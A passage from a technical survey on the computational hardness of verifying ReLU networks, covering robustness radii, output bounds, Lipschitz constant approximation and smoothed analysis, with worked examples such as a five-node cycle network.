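| Shrunken formula, pixels in steps of 1/255 | not needed | not needed | anything below 255 |

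### What the set-cover theorem adds

The 3-SAT networks rule out much larger factors than the set-cover networks, but they need negated variables, whose terms fall as the input rises. The set-cover networks are monotone, and the fallback argument can't work for monotone networks because setting every input to its maximum and checking the output shows whether such a network is positive anywhere within a given range.

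The same observation bounds the approximation ratio. In a monotone network, the most damaging change of ℓ∞ size t raises every input by t, so bisection on t finds the ℓ∞ radius quickly. The ℓ1 size of any change is at least its ℓ∞ size and at most D times as large. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore also a certified ℓ1 radius, and the true ℓ1 radius is at most D times as large. This holds whatever the weights, so no monotone network can produce the exponential factors of the fallback construction.

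The set-cover theorem shows that choosing which inputs to change is by itself hard to approximate. The hardness does not depend on a remote example that an attacker would never try.

Monotone networks with more layers are harder. *On the Approximability of Parameterized Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problem of making a circuit of AND and OR gates output "true" with as few true inputs as possible. Such a circuit becomes a monotone ReLU network if each input u_j is replaced by u_j − ½, each AND by a minimum and each OR by a maximum. The ℓ1 radius at zero is then half the smallest number of true inputs needed.

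Set cover corresponds to two levels of gates, an AND of ORs. With three levels, an earlier result by Dinur and Safra rules out a factor of 2^(log^(1−o(1)) n), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of ln n but stays below every fixed power of n. The best polynomial-time algorithms that Guruswami and colleagues list guarantee a factor of about N^(1/3) for three and four levels, where N counts gates and variables. The exponent rises to 2/3 for five and six levels and approaches 1 as levels are added. For three or more levels, the best factor achievable in polynomial time lies between these bounds.

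### When a guaranteed factor is useful

Someone who uses a certificate usually cares about changes only up to some size R, and a true radius of 1,000R is no better than a radius of R. The Lipschitz certificate |F(x0)|/L, where x0 is the input and L the Lipschitz constant, then falls short of the relevant radius by a factor of at most

R × L / |F(x0)|

A guarantee weaker than this number is useless to a user who knows L. The number does not depend on the choice of units. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies R by 255 and divides L by 255, and scaling the output multiplies L and F(x0) by the same factor. So a distant fallback and a shrunken formula describe the same difficulty.

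With the ℓ∞ norm, the fallback network has L = 1 and |F(0)| = 3/4, and its decision always flips just past M. With R = M, the Lipschitz certificate therefore guarantees a factor of 4M/3. The radius is 3/4 for satisfiable formulas and M for unsatisfiable ones, so an algorithm that guaranteed any smaller factor would solve 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor on these networks than the Lipschitz certificate does.

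For other networks this factor may be small. If R = 0.03, the output is −2 and L = 100, the factor is 1.5, so a better algorithm could improve the guarantee only slightly. If L is 10,000 instead, the factor is 150. Limits on the weights help by limiting L, but the bound on L from multiplying row sums grows quickly with depth. For ten matrices with row sums of 2, the bound is 1,024, so even modest weights can leave a wide range of factors in which a better guarantee would be useful.

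## Hardness of bounding a network's output

Most verifiers certify a radius by bounding the network's output over a ball, so the quality of their certificates depends on how closely a fast method can approximate the maximum output. How hard this maximum is to approximate depends on how one measures the error.

### Three measures of error

Suppose that a network's outputs over an input region range from a minimum l to a maximum u, and that a verifier proves an upper bound B, which is at least u. Three numbers describe how far B lies above u:

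- The multiplicative factor is B/u.
- The absolute error is B − u.
- The relative error is (B − u)/(u − l), the absolute error divided by the width of the output range.

The table starts from a network with outputs between −3 and 1 and a bound of 2, then shifts or scales the output and the bound together.

| Change | Output range | Bound | Factor | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
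| none | −3 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| add 99 | 96 to 100 | 101 | 1.01 | 1 | 25% |
| subtract 1 | −4 to 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 25% |
| multiply by 10 | −30 to 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 25% |

Changing the last bias shifts the network's output, and rescaling the last layer's weights and bias scales it. Neither change makes the network harder to analyse, but only the relative error stays the same under both. The factor is especially sensitive to shifts when the maximum is near zero. For example, if the maximum is 1 and the upper bound is 2, adding 99 to the output puts the bound within 1% of the maximum, while subtracting 1 makes the maximum zero and leaves no finite factor. If the maximum is negative, no valid upper bound can lie within a factor above 1 of it. Verification checks whether the output stays at or below zero, so the factor is most demanding for properties that hold by a small margin.

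### Zero or positive

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum output of a ReLU network within any constant factor unless P = NP, even when the network has only one hidden layer. The networks used in the proof have no biases, so their output at the origin is 0, and the maximum u over a region around the origin is either 0 or positive. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned a bound B between u and C·u. Then B would be positive exactly when u is, so the algorithm would decide whether the network's output is positive anywhere, which is an NP-complete problem. This argument works for any C, even one that grows with the network. Froese and colleagues (2026) accordingly rule out approximation within any multiplicative factor for the maximum over a polyhedron,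 a region described by linear inequalities.

The NP-completeness proof uses a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Each edge has a whole-number weight w_ij, which may be negative. The network has one input per node and two neurons per edge:

F(x) = sum over edges of w_ij × (ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i)) = sum over edges of w_ij × |x_i − x_j|

A cut divides the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, F equals the weight of the cut. For any other input x, each threshold t gives a cut that separates the nodes with x_i > t from the rest. An edge between nodes i and j crosses this cut exactly when t lies between x_i and x_j, so integrating the cut's weight over t counts the edge's weight |x_i − x_j| times. The integral therefore equals F(x), and if F(x) is positive,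 at least one of the cuts must have positive weight. So F is positive somewhere exactly when the graph has a cut of positive weight, and Froese and colleagues prove that deciding this is NP-complete.

Suppose a triangle with nodes a, b and c has weight 1 on edge ab and weight −1 on the other two edges. Then F = |a − b| − |a − c| − |b − c|, which is never positive, because the distance from a to b is at most the distance via c. Raising the weight of ab to 2 makes the maximum positive, since separating a from the other nodes then gives a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1. Even a verifier that guaranteed only a factor of one million would have to return exactly 0 for the original triangle. The number of cuts to check grows from three in a triangle to 2^(n−1) − 1 in a graph with n nodes.

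Multiplying all inputs by a positive number multiplies F by the same number, so if F is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. The hardness therefore holds for every input region that contains a ball, because moving the origin to the ball's centre ensures that F is positive somewhere in the region if it is positive anywhere.

### One zonotope inside another

Froese and colleagues also state the question geometrically. The zonotope of vectors w_1, …, w_k is the set of all sums t_1·w_1 + … + t_k·w_k with every t_i between 0 and 1. Two vectors in the plane give a parallelogram, and more vectors a polygon with more sides. The reach of a zonotope in a direction x is the largest value of y·x over its points y. Setting t_i = 1 if w_i·x is positive and t_i = 0 otherwise maximizes y·x, so the reach is the sum of ReLU(w_i·x).

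A network with one hidden layer and no biases is a difference of two such sums. Each neuron's input weights can be scaled so that its output weight is +1 or −1. The neurons with output weight +1 then define a zonotope Z⁺, those with −1 define Z⁻, and the output at x is the reach of Z⁺ minus the reach of Z⁻. The output is positive for some x exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, its reach is no greater than that of Z⁻ in any direction, so the output is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a flat surface separates that point from Z⁻, and the output is positive in the direction perpendicular to the surface, pointing away from Z⁻.

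For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the unit square, and the vector (1, 1) gives its diagonal. The diagonal lies inside the square, so ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(x_2) is never positive. Replacing (1, 1) by (1, 2) gives a segment that leaves the square through its top. The output at the upward-pointing input (0, 1) is then 2 − 0 − 1 = 1.

That value is also the distance from the tip of the segment to the square. In general, the maximum output over inputs of ℓ2 length at most 1 is the greatest distance from any point of Z⁺ to Z⁻. Approximating this distance within any factor requires knowing whether it is zero, which means knowing whether Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻. Containment of zonotopes is a standard problem in robotics and control, and Kulmburg and Althoff proved in 2021 that it is coNP-hard. Their proof gives a second proof of the result for networks.

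### Maximum cuts

Distinguishing 0 from a small positive number may seem an unreasonable demand. But approximation is also hard when the maximum is large. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considers the graph network with every edge weight equal to 1:

G(x) = sum over edges of (ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i))

Over the unit box, where every input lies between 0 and 1, the maximum of G is the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are split in two. The threshold argument proves this, because only thresholds between 0 and 1 contribute, so G(x) is an average of cut sizes and cannot exceed the largest. Setting the inputs to 0 for one group of a maximum cut and 1 for the other reaches that value. Soltanalian instead changes one input at a time. With the others fixed, G is a convex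 function of that input, so moving it to at least one of 0 or 1 does not lower the output. After one pass, every input is 0 or 1.

The maximum cut always contains at least half the edges, so the maximum of G is far from zero. Håstad proved in 2001 that approximating the maximum cut to better than 16/17 of its true size is NP-hard, so no fast verifier can guarantee an upper bound within a factor below 17/16 unless P = NP. G is 0 when all inputs are equal, so its maximum is also the width of its output range. Under the same assumption, no fast verifier can guarantee a relative error below 1/16, or 6.25%, when estimating that width.

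No fixed guarantee on absolute error is possible. The maximum cut is a whole number, so if all output weights are multiplied by one million, an upper bound with an absolute error below one million still determines the maximum cut exactly. A larger multiplier rules out a larger error.

The limit on the approximation factor is mild by comparison, because the hardness result for these networks covers only bounds within a few percent of the maximum. The number of edges is already an upper bound within a factor of 2, and semidefinite programs give tighter bounds.

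### The five-node cycle

Those last few percent can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take five nodes in a ring, with an edge between each pair of neighbours. The network has five inputs and ten neurons:

G(x) = |x_1 − x_2| + |x_2 − x_3| + |x_3 − x_4| + |x_4 − x_5| + |x_5 − x_1|

A walk around the ring ends in the group where it began, so it switches groups an even number of times. This means at most four of the five edges can join different groups. The inputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 give 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4, so the true maximum is 4. Counting edges gives an upper bound of 5, which is 1.25 times the true maximum, a relative error of 25%.

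Subtracting 4 from the output gives a network whose output never exceeds 0. To prove this property, a verifier needs an upper bound of exactly 4 on the original network's output. The edge count and the standard interval, linear and semidefinite bounds all exceed 4 here, so none of them can prove it. The bound of 5 is still enough to show that G stays below 6.

For every graph, subtracting a whole number k from G gives a network whose output is positive for some input exactly when some cut has more than k edges. Approximating the maximum of G within a factor of 2 is trivial, but approximating the maximum of G − k within any factor is NP-hard, although the two networks differ in only one bias.

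### Range approximation

The relative error stays moderate in these shifted networks, but with more layers, guaranteeing a bound on relative error is also hard. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) study networks whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. Their δ-range approximation problem is to find one number within δ of the minimum output and another within δ of the maximum. Answering ½ for both always works if δ is at least ½, but they prove that the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard for every smaller δ.

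The NP-hardness proof turns a 3-SAT formula with k clauses into a network with three hidden layers:

1. The first layer takes the terms of the clauses, again x_i or 1 − x_i. It maps terms of at most 0.6 to values between −0.2 and −0.1, and terms of at least 0.7 to values between 0.5 and 0.6.
2. The second layer adds up the three values for each clause. It maps sums of at least 0.1 to values between 1/(2k) and 1/k, and sums of at most 0 to −1 or less.
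3. The third layer adds up the clause values. It maps totals of at least ½ to more than ½ + δ, and totals of at most 0 to less than ½ − δ.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, every clause has a true term, so its sum is at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. The k clause values then add up to at least ½, and the output exceeds ½ + δ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, we can take any input and call a variable true if its value is at least 0.6. Some clause is false under this assignment, so all three of its terms are at most 0.6 and its clause value is −1 or less. The other clauses contribute at most (k − 1)/k in total, so the total is below 0 and the output is below ½ − δ. Estimating the maximum to within δ is therefore enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. To prove coNP-hardness, Wang and colleagues use a similar network whose minimum output can be used to decide whether a formula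 is true under every assignment.

The proof applies to all activation functions that Wang and colleagues call squashable. Copies of such a function, together with addition and multiplication by constants, are enough to build a nondecreasing function that levels off at different heights on the left and right. Sigmoid and tanh already have this shape. ReLU does not level off on the right, but ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Larger weights make the rise as steep as the three layers require. Replacing ReLU with another common activation function therefore does not avoid the hardness.

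With ReLUs, the third layer can be exact, because 2·ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − ½) is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z ≥ ½. The maximum output is then 1 if the formula is satisfiable, and the output is 0 everywhere if it isn't. This strengthens the result for all three measures of error. To guarantee any factor, a verifier would have to return exactly 0 for unsatisfiable formulas. The same is true for any guaranteed relative error, because the output range has no width for those formulas. A sound verifier that always returns 1, the largest output allowed, has an absolute error of at most 1. Guaranteeing an absolute error below 1 would distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, so no fast sound verifier can do it on these networks unless P = NP.

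Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the problem's difficulty, for networks that run in polynomial time on inputs of finite precision. The range is from a to b if there exist inputs with outputs a and b, and all inputs have outputs between a and b. Statements of the form "there exists … such that for all …" define a class called Σ2, and those with the opposite order define Π2. The two conditions on the range can be stated in either order, so the problem lies in both classes. Wang and colleagues write Δ2 for the overlap of Σ2 and Π2 and call range approximation Δ2-intermediate, meaning that it is in Δ2 and at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP.

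This label overstates the problem's difficulty. Δ2 usually denotes a smaller class, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for NP, and range approximation is in that class. The question "does some input give an output of at least c?" is in NP, so bisection on c finds the maximum, and a similar search finds the minimum. For δ = 0.1, three questions are enough for each end of the range. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for approximating the range.

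The result also limits the design of networks that are easy to verify. Wang and colleagues prove that every continuous function on a closed, bounded box has an approximating network whose interval bounds, which treat each neuron separately, are nearly exact on every smaller box. Their construction may need exponentially many neurons. Unless P = NP, no fast method can convert every network into an equally accurate one with such tight interval bounds, because the new network's bounds would approximate the original network's range.

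### Few inputs

All these constructions need many inputs. With few inputs, most combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur, and a verifier can solve one linear program for each combination that does, over the region of inputs that produces it. Froese and colleagues (2026) show that this finds the exact maximum over a polyhedron in time n^((ℓ−1)d), up to a polynomial factor, for a network with d inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most n neurons per layer. The five-node cycle has only 30 regions. Each of its five differences can be positive or negative, which gives 32 combinations, but the differences around a ring add up to zero, so they can't all have the same sign. Solving 30 linear programs therefore proves that the maximum is 4. With ten inputs and a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the bound on the running time is around 10^30. Under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP,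 Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep the exponent fixed as d grows, even if it only approximates the maximum within some factor.

For a network of any depth with a known upper bound L on its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm, evaluating the network on a grid approximates its maximum output without any linear programs. Dividing each side of the unit box into k equal parts produces k^d small boxes, and every input lies within 1/(2k) of the centre of one of them. The largest output at the centres plus L/(2k) is therefore an upper bound on the maximum, with an absolute error of at most L/(2k).

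In the cycle network, moving every input by at most ε changes each of the five terms by at most 2ε, so L = 10 is valid. With k = 50, the grid has 312.5 million centres, which a computer can evaluate quickly. The largest output among them is 3.92, so the bound is 3.92 + 0.1 = 4.02, which doesn't prove that the output never exceeds 4. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the same grid would need about 10^1332 evaluations.

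The grid's error also depends on how tight the Lipschitz bound L is. For every graph, the network's exact Lipschitz constant is twice the maximum cut (8 for the cycle), so computing this constant is as hard as computing the network's maximum output.

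## Hardness of approximating Lipschitz constants

Once L is known, computing the Lipschitz certificate |F(x0)|/L for a new input x0 takes one run of the network, which gives the margin |F(x0)|. The certificate can be poor because the estimate of L is too high, or because the true radius is far larger than the margin divided by L even when L is exact.

### An exact constant with a poor certificate

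An upper bound on L that is at most α times too high shrinks the certified radius by at most the same factor α. No such guarantee connects the margin divided by L to the robustness radius r0. Take a network with one input:

F(x) = ReLU(x) − 1000·ReLU(−x) − 1

At x = 0 the output is −1, and the decision flips just past x = 1, so r0 = 1. The slope to the left of 0 is 1000, so L = 1000 and the certified radius is only 0.001. Moving left makes the output more negative and cannot flip the decision, but L is the largest slope on either side. Replacing 1000 with a large enough number makes the approximation ratio as bad as desired, even though L is known exactly.

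A verifier can instead use the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change within a region. If L_R is the constant for the ball of radius R around x0, then the smaller of R and |F(x0)|/L_R is a certified radius. This doesn't help here, because every ball around 0 contains part of the steep slope. Ignoring downward slopes would fix this example, but not one where the output rises by ½ and falls back within a distance of 0.001 right next to the input.

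### One hidden layer

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same neurons stay active, and its Lipschitz constant L is the largest size of its gradient (the list of its slopes) over all these regions. The gradient's size depends on the norm used to measure input changes. It is the sum of the absolute slopes for ℓ∞, the largest absolute slope for ℓ1, and the gradient's Euclidean length for ℓ2.

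*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved that computing L exactly in the ℓ2 norm is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. All output weights in the network used for the proof are 1, so its gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons. These vectors are linearly independent, so for any subset of neurons, some input activates exactly that subset. Computing L then means finding the subset of vectors with the longest sum. The squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the on-off choices, and maximising such functions is NP-hard.

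Froese and colleagues extend the result to every ℓp norm with a network that encodes the search for a clique, a set of k points in a graph that are all linked to each other. With T = k + k(k − 1)/2, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if the graph has such a clique and at most 8T² − 8 if it doesn't. For k = 10 these bounds are 24,200 and 24,192, so the proof does not show that estimating the constant to within 1% is hard.

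The maximum-cut network, whose ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is twice the maximum cut, gives a larger gap. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 17/16 unless P = NP. Semidefinite programs achieve a constant factor if the maximum runs over all combinations of active neurons, including those that no input produces.

### Independent sets

Local Lipschitz constants are hard to approximate even within much larger factors. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) rules out a guaranteed factor of d^(1−c) in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms for every constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. The paper assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI has since refuted, but Froese and colleagues list the result as NP-hardness, which needs only P ≠ NP.

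Jordan and Dimakis start from the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, meaning the largest set of points with no links between them. Zuckerman proved in 2007 that approximating its size within n^(1−c) is NP-hard for graphs with n points. A simple network shows how this hardness carries over to L. It has an input x_i for each point and one extra input y, all between 0 and 1. Let g_i be x_i minus the inputs of all points linked to i, and let

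F(x, y) = sum over points of (ReLU(g_i) − ReLU(g_i − n·y))

Each term is 0 if g_i is negative, and otherwise it is the smaller of g_i and n·y. Two linked points can't both have a positive g_i, because each one's input would have to exceed the other's. The points with nonzero terms therefore form an independent set. Each term adds at most n to the size of the gradient, because n·y has a single slope of n and g_i has at most n slopes of size 1. So L is at most n times the size of the largest independent set.

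The network reaches this value when the inputs of a largest independent set are close to 1, the others are close to 0, and y is just above 0. Every node in the set then contributes n·y. In the ring of five nodes, a largest independent set has two nodes, so L = 5 × 2 = 10. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the output is 10y until y reaches 1/5.

The network has n + 1 inputs and 2n neurons, so the factor is almost linear in both. This factor can hardly be larger for these networks, because L always lies between n and n², so n² is an upper bound within a factor of n. The argument requires nonnegative inputs. Adding a layer that applies ReLU to every input removes this condition, and the same hardness holds for the Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

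### Why a second hidden layer rules out every factor

Froese and colleagues show that approximating the Lipschitz constant L within any factor is NP-hard in every ℓp norm for networks with two hidden layers (three layers in papers that count the output layer). They start from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network F with one hidden layer ever has a positive output, and pass F's output through one more ReLU. If F is never positive, ReLU(F) is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so an estimate within any factor distinguishes the two cases, as it does for the maximum output.

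The triangle network |a − b| − |a − c| − |b − c| illustrates the effect. Its ℓ∞ constants, before and after the weight of |a − b| rises from 1 to 2, are:

| Weight of \|a − b\| | F ever positive? | L of F | L of ReLU(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 6 | 6 |

The extra ReLU turns a ratio of 1.5 into an infinite one.

This proof can't work with one hidden layer, because a fast algorithm can check whether such a network is constant. Each neuron bends the output along a flat boundary that runs through the whole input space, and only neurons with the same boundary can cancel the bend. The algorithm groups the neurons by boundary, then checks that the bends in each group cancel and that no slope remains. After a second ReLU, bends may exist only in a small region where F is positive, and finding that region is the hard problem.

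The hardness also holds when the Lipschitz constant is never 0. Multiplying ReLU(F) by a large number M and adding a new input y gives M·ReLU(F) + y. For the graph networks with whole-number weights, the ℓ∞ constant of this new function is 1 if F is never positive and at least 2M + 1 otherwise. Since M can be exponentially large, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within even an exponential factor unless P = NP.

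### Networks with a single input

Hardness proofs can use depth instead of many inputs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 22/21 for networks with one input. The proof uses the tent function 2·min(x, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it n times gives a sawtooth with 2^n linear pieces, so a network with a few neurons per layer can divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2^n intervals.

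Each interval stands for one assignment of true and false to n variables. Given a list of clauses with two terms each, the network adds one tent of slope 2^(n+1) on an interval for each clause that its assignment satisfies. L is therefore 2^(n+1) times the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. For example, at most three of the four clauses "(a or b)", "(a or not b)", "(not a or b)" and "(not a or not b)" can be true at once, so L = 8 × 3 = 24. The threshold 22/21 comes from Håstad's hardness result for maximizing the number of satisfied clauses.

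Froese and colleagues have since ruled out approximation within any factor for one-input networks. Their network extracts the digits of its input, one per layer, and feeds them into a hard network. In this proof, the depth grows with the number of digits, while in the proof by Li and colleagues it grows with the number of variables. This growth is unavoidable unless P = NP, because a one-input network of fixed depth has only polynomially many linear pieces, and a computer can check them all in polynomial time.

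### How far estimates overshoot

The standard upper bound on L in the ℓ2 norm multiplies the largest stretching factors of the layers. It is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most passes through the ReLUs into the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux trained two-input networks with 20 neurons per layer, small enough to estimate L by grid search:

| Layers | Product of layers | SeqLip | Grid search |
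|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |

SeqLip, an improved method, accounts for the ReLUs between each pair of neighbouring layers. For a ten-layer network, its estimate is still more than 140 times the grid-search value, while the product of the layers' spectral norms is more than 1,100 times as large. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, SeqLip's estimate was about 5 million and the product was about 36 million.

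Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local constants with mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with on-off choices. This took 69 seconds on average for networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. On these networks, a linear relaxation took a quarter of a second and overestimated L by 39%, while the product bound overestimated it by 213%. On small networks trained on synthetic data, the errors were 362% and 997%. Taking the largest gradient at random inputs underestimated L by 42% on the digit networks. Dividing the margin by such an underestimate gives a radius 1.7 times as large as L justifies, so it does not certify robustness.

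### Convex networks

An input-convex network has only nonnegative weights after the first layer, which makes its output a convex function of the input. With one hidden layer, biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant L, and rescaling makes every output weight 1. The gradient is then the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, which lies in the zonotope generated by all the neurons' weight vectors. So L is the largest norm of any point in this zonotope, using the same norm as for gradients.

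The Lipschitz certificate can be exact for these networks. Let f be such a network without biases, and let F = f − c for a positive number c. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show for the ℓ2 norm that f reaches the value L at some input of length 1, and the same argument works for the other norms. Since f(0) = 0 and f grows in proportion to the distance from 0 along any direction, the decision at 0 flips just past a distance of c/L. The radius is therefore exactly the margin c divided by L, so the radius and L are equally hard to approximate.

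For example, the weight vectors (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (0, −2) have their largest sum when only the first two are active. It is (1, 3) in all three norms. With c = 10:

| Norm | L | Radius at 0 | Exact computation for convex networks with d inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 | 3.33 | polynomial time |
| ℓ2 | 3.16 | 3.16 | NP-hard, with an exponent that grows with d |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | 2.5 | NP-hard, but 2^d times a polynomial is enough |

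For ℓ1 and one hidden layer, one can compute the Lipschitz constant by summing the positive entries and the negative entries separately in each coordinate and taking the largest total. For deeper convex networks, Froese and colleagues compute it with 2d linear programs for ℓ1 and 2^d for ℓ∞, one for each combination of signs. The maximum-cut network is input-convex, so the ℓ∞ problem is NP-hard when d is unbounded.

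The hard networks of Scaman and Virmaux are also convex, but they need many inputs. Whether the ℓ2 problem is easier with few inputs remained open until August 2026, when Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that no algorithm can keep the exponent of its running time fixed as the number of inputs d grows, even if each neuron has at most nine nonzero weights. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞, and reports that a pipeline of AI agents independently found a proof for ℓ2. These results assume FPT ≠ W[1], a conjecture which implies that the exponent of the running time for finding a clique of k vertices must grow with k.

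Convexity makes the radius easy to compute at inputs where F is positive. The inputs with the opposite decision form a convex set, so convex optimisation finds the distance to the nearest one in polynomial time to any fixed accuracy, and a verifier doesn't need L.

### The price of accuracy

Approximating L is feasible for convex networks with one hidden layer and few inputs. Froese and colleagues describe a sampling algorithm by Shenmaier that works for any norm. With probability 1 − 1/e (about 63%), it finds a point of the zonotope whose norm is at least (1 − ε)L. Its running time is (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial in d and the number of neurons.

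In the ℓ2 case, checking a finite set of directions is enough to approximate L. For a given direction, the sum of the weight vectors that have a positive inner product with it is the farthest point of the zonotope in that direction. If the direction is within ε of the best one, this point has length at least (1 − ε)L. About (1 + 2/ε)^d directions are enough to have one within ε of every possible direction. For ε = 0.1 this is 21^d, which is about 4 million for five inputs but more than 10^1036 for a 784-pixel image.

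The sampled value never exceeds L, so it must be divided by 1 − ε to give an upper bound. That bound holds only with the stated probability, but repeating the algorithm 20 times and keeping the largest value reduces the risk of failure to less than one in 400 million.

High accuracy takes a lot of computing time even for deterministic algorithms. Das and colleagues cite a deterministic algorithm by Cao and colleagues whose running time grows as ε^(−(d−1)/2) when the number of inputs, d, is fixed. With 21 inputs, each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies this by 10^10. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove, again assuming FPT ≠ W[1], that the exponent of 1/ε must grow with d for every deterministic algorithm.

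Their proof encodes each choice among m options as a polygon inscribed in a circle. Only the corners lie at the full distance from the centre, and each pair of opposite corners stands for one option. For any other sum of a subset of the polygon's vectors, the squared distance is smaller by at least a fraction 1/(6(m² + 1)²), which is one part in 61,206 for ten options. An algorithm has to detect differences this small to solve the encoded problem, so the proof rules out fast algorithms only at high accuracy. It does not rule out a fast algorithm guaranteed to be accurate to within 10% when the network has few inputs.

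## Whether noise, narrow layers or weaker assumptions remove the hardness

The hardness proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights, and most of these networks have layers that widen with the problem they encode. Some of the proofs also assume more than P ≠ NP. The problems remain hard when random noise is added to the weights, and also when each layer is limited to four neurons. One of the stronger assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. Some lower bounds on running time therefore lose their support, but results that need only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

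### Noise on the weights

Some hard instances depend on exact weights. For example, the triangle network |a − b| − |a − c| − |b − c| has a maximum of exactly 0, but raising the weight of its first term from 1 to 1.001 makes the maximum positive. If every hard network were this sensitive to its weights, a little random noise might make verification easy.

Smoothed analysis tests whether a problem stays hard when its instances are slightly noisy. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise slightly changes the numbers in it, and the analysis averages the algorithm's running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used this method in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, although it takes exponential time on some contrived instances.

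Soltanalian proves that exact verification of ReLU networks stays hard when random noise is added to the weights and biases. Each weight or bias q becomes q + σZ, rounded to a fine grid and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. Here Z is a normally distributed random number with standard deviation 1, and σ is the noise level. At σ = 2^−11, about 0.0005, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of all networks, unless NP lies in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists expect BPP to equal P, so they consider the assumption that NP does not lie in BPP nearly as safe as P ≠ NP.

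### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas with exactly three terms per clause. A term is again x_i for a variable and 1 − x_i for a negated one, with inputs between 0 and 1. A clause with terms a, b and c gets four ReLUs:

⅔ × (ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)) − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

Suppose every input is 0 or 1 and the clause has k true terms. The first three ReLUs together contribute k/3, and the last subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1. A satisfied clause therefore contributes ⅓ whether it has one, two or three true terms, and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0.

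Intermediate inputs never do better. Let δ_i be the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. Soltanalian's algebra shows that the output equals the sum of min((a + b + c)/3, ⅓) over all clauses, minus a penalty of δ_i/3 for every appearance of x_i in a clause. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 removes the whole penalty. It lowers the sum only at clauses that the rounded assignment leaves unsatisfied. In such a clause every term equals its δ_i, so the loss is at most the penalty that the clause's own terms caused. With m clauses, the maximum over the box is therefore

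(m − the smallest possible number of unsatisfied clauses) / 3

For example, three variables allow eight clauses with different patterns of negation, and every assignment violates exactly one of them. The network for these clauses has 32 ReLUs and a maximum output of 7/3.

The output at the centre of the box is −m/6, so checking whether the output stays below a positive threshold is the same as checking whether any ℓ∞ change of size up to ½ flips the decision at the centre.

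### Why the gap survives

Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A threshold of 19m/60 separates the two cases with a margin of m/60 on each side.

The network has at most 14 weights and biases per clause, plus four more. Changing one of them shifts the output anywhere in the box by at most twice the change, and often by less. These multipliers add up to at most 23m, where m is the number of clauses. Since a standard normal number has an average size of about 0.8, the average shift is at most 0.8 × 23m × 2^−11, or about 0.009m, roughly half the margin of 0.0167m. The sum of many independent changes is rarely far from its average, so the probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).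 For 64 clauses or more, that is below 0.04%.

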